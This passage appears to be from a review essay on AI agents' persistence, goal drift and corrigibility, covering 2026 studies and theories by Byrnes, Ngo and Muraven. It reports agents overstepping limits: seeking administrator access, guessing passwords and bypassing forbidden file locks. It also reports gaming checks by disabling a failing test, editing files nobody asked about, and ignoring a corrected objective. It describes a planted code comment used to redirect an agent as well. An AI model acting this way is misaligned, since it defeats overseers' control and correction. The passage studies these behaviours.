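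The smallest model's tendency was closer to a habit. When its context showed one button pressed repeatedly, it chose that button up to 96% of the time, even if the button gave low rewards. The largest model did so only 14% of the time.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by rewarding them for their winnings. Training weakened, but did not remove, the tendencies to leave buttons untried and to copy the most frequent choice. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When its context contained few repetitions, it copied the most frequent choice 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied heavily after many repetitions. Adding a reward for trying new buttons raised the share it explored from 50% to 70%.

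*PaperGuide* (2026) applied a similar test to models with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. When its reasoning was correct, a model trained to read scientific papers took the correct action 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary model. But both models reasoned correctly on fewer than one step in five.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for gaps between knowing and doing. A model may lack the relevant ability, have it but not use it unless prompted, or represent the relevant information without any connection to its choice of action. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) provides evidence for the last explanation. Researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state, and it separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1%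 of the dangerous cases.

The paper's gap of 53 percentage points compares two different measures. The first is the chance that the classifier ranks a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, and the second is the share of dangerous cases that the model detected. A classifier may also extract information that the model never uses.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested more directly whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions. The researchers inserted the reasoning a model had written for one decision into another and required the model to act at once. The action followed the inserted reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore influence what a model does, which makes it more puzzling that Gemma 2 so often ignored its own calculations.

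### Carrying on when it is time to stop

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software bugs to fix and put obstacles in their way. One agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, had no permission to change the files it needed to repair. Within five steps, it had failed to edit the files, seen that they belonged to the administrator, and failed to change their permissions. Only a person could help, but the agent kept trying to edit the files, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

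For each obstacle, Chen and colleagues specified what evidence would show the agent how it should respond. When only outside help could resolve the obstacle, agents found enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 of the 80 steps allowed. Agents could always end a run by reporting that they hadn't verified a fix. In a second version, they also had a tool for asking a person for help and instructions on when to use it.

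| After the agent had enough evidence | Without the help tool | With the help tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued to the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request, such as guessing a password | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Chen and colleagues detected no unsafe requests before the agent had enough evidence, and they conclude that excessive persistence drives unsafe behaviour. The timing only weakly supports this, because most of a long run comes after that point (step 7.5). Better evidence is that agents made fewer unsafe requests when they had a tool for asking for help, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of its instructions.

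The tool also led one model to give up too early. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes asked for help with faults that would have cleared on a retry, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. On a separate set of tasks, it asked for help in 16.3% of the runs that needed it, and in 42.5% when a simple monitor reminded it of the evidence. The monitor worked much like the override in Bratman's design.

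Telling agents how many actions they have doesn't teach them when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept consulting sources they had already judged useless. Those told they had eight actions tended to answer on the eighth. When the limit was doubled, they tended to answer on the sixteenth and were no more successful.

Other agents stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which search agents trained with rewards answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) tests several ways of training agents to ask questions until a task is done and then stop, and finds that every version that was better at one was worse at the other.

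Agents may also do work that nobody requested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real programming sessions and had one model continue each as the user and another as the agent. In one version, the user only asked questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 sessions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra, though some of these edits changed only comments or documentation. In one session, Kimi K3 noted that the message was a question but that "it might be inviting a solution", then edited the file.

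When a model needed to change a locked file, it tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. The models may have taken the lock for a fault, since no rule mentioned it. Once the instructions forbade changing locked files, Terra and DeepSeek never tried to get around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

In cases like these, the agent's urge and its goal lead to the same action. Unlocking the file is both a practised response to an error message and a means of finishing the task. The agent neglects a limit on how it may finish. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards completion, which could strengthen both the response and the goal, but they didn't test this by changing the training.

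Developers have reported similar behaviour outside such tests. Lim and Neo cite 2026 reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe models that tried to get around restrictions or went beyond what the user had authorised.

### Rival accounts of pulls and goals

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, thinks people's urges and endorsed desires come from different rewards. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he proposes that the brain contains an "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to be liked or even to imagine being liked. A person's endorsed desires are roughly those that would impress her friends and idols if they could read her mind. Her other rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, mostly produce urges, so she can want candy while wishing she didn't.

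On this account, a goal can compete with an urge because it also brings an immediate reward. Someone saving for a car feels proud of the plan long before she has the car. This extends Salamon's point about social approval. The theory is hard to test because Byrnes can explain almost any endorsed desire by supposing an imagined admirer. The theory also explains where second-order desires come from, but not why they should have more authority than urges, which was Watson's question to Frankfurt.

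Byrnes expects that future AI agents trained mainly through rewards will lack Approval Reward unless developers build it in. Such an agent could still have conflicting desires, but it would have little reason to disown any of them. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would also want to keep that desire, because losing it would make a cure less likely. Language models imitate people, so they behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. Byrnes doesn't take a side on whether this would last in more powerful models. He says in the comments that he isn't presenting Approval Reward as a definite solution for AI safety.

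In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, contrasts two ways of representing an agent's goals. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, while a goal-model represents how the agent wants the world to be. An architect, for example, might imagine a cathedral in detail without being able to score every other cathedral. An agent that is close to its goal can steer toward it by correcting errors, like a rocket locked on a target. A student who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to do this and must first choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by steering too, picking whichever plan best preserves their idea of who they are.

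Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and it doesn't yet explain what happens when an urge interferes. A commenter describes a simple program that suggests one answer. The program learns to predict how players behave in games that end in a win, then does whatever it predicts. It has no separate measure of how good an outcome is. If language models work partly this way, inherited drift is easy to understand, because an agent that has drifted for 30 quarters will probably drift in the next one. Menon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

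Shard theory, an earlier proposal that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, treats urges and goals as the same kind of thing. They argued that a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so a baby who enjoys some juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in view. In their account, a learner gradually acquires many such influences, or "shards", which compete and bargain, and some of which learn to plan. This fits the behaviour of the coding agents that drifted toward security when comments in the code mentioned it. Byrnes's view that models imitate people who care about approval also fits, and no experiment described here was designed to distinguish the two accounts. Byrnes lists shard theory among the explanations of human behaviour that he finds wrong or unsatisfying.

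### Protecting an objective without freezing it

The usual protections against drift are to make the agent plan in advance and to check its work at the end. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow its plan, and that a final check can come after much wasted effort. It proposes a second agent, trained to detect and correct drift while the first is working. Catching drift early helps because drift can build up from steps that each look reasonable. But the second agent can also misunderstand the objective and steer the first away from it.

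*Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) proposed limiting an agent's persistence. The agent has several conflicting basic goals and suppresses the others while it pursues one. This suppression weakens over time until the agent switches goals, even if it has been making good progress. Muraven hoped that this "goal fatigue" would prevent an AI from pursuing one goal to the exclusion of everything else, as in the thought experiment about a machine that only makes paperclips.

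Muraven based the idea on research into ego depletion, which the large replications have since undermined. An engineer could still build an agent that tires of its goals, even if people don't tire in this way. The bigger problem is that fatigue depends on time, not evidence. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent that tired at step 40 would typically waste more than 30 steps after it could have known it was stuck. It might also abandon a long repair that was going well.

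Fatigue could also weaken commitments that an agent should keep. If an agent refrains from unlocking a file because a rule forbids it, its restraint would fade the longer it waited. Muraven expects switching between goals to correct a badly specified goal in the long run, but this works only if the other goals are better.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift from their objective may also lack *corrigibility*, meaning openness to correction by people who are entitled to change that objective. They ran each model for 15 quarters with the profit objective, then edited the system prompt to call for lower emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, as did Qwen3-235B. The models may not have noticed the edit, since no new message announced it, but the result was the same as if they had rejected the correction.

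The table compares the standard versions of three models with GPT-5.1:

| Model | Resists emails and news | Recovers from another agent's drift | Adopts the new objective | Follows the system prompt over a user who contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Not fully | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No | No | Often |

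GPT-5.1 passed every test, so an agent can resist pressure and still accept correction. But the tests made doing both easier than usual. The correction came through the system prompt and the pressure came from elsewhere, so an agent could pass by obeying the system prompt and ignoring everything else.

That rule would often fail at work, where legitimate corrections arrive in many ways. One comment in Saebo and colleagues' code was a "mandatory privacy compliance notice". It said that auditors had found personal data in the program's output, and it banned a practice that the agent's instructions required. The researchers invented the notice, but a real company might leave one like it. An agent that disregarded all such comments would be harder to manipulate but would also miss a genuine legal warning. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds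 that testers have no agreed criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities in response to new intelligence.

Developers face a similar choice during training, which Byrnes discusses in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If rewards keep reshaping an AI's desires, the AI may learn to exploit flaws in the rewards. If developers stop reshaping them, the desires will depend on accidents of early training and may generalize poorly to new situations. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

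An agent that found the compliance notice could stop and ask someone, as Chen and colleagues' agents did when they had a tool for it. It would then not have to decide whether the notice was genuine. This works only if the agent recognises the conflict and someone is available to answer, and an agent that asked about every comment in the code would get little done.
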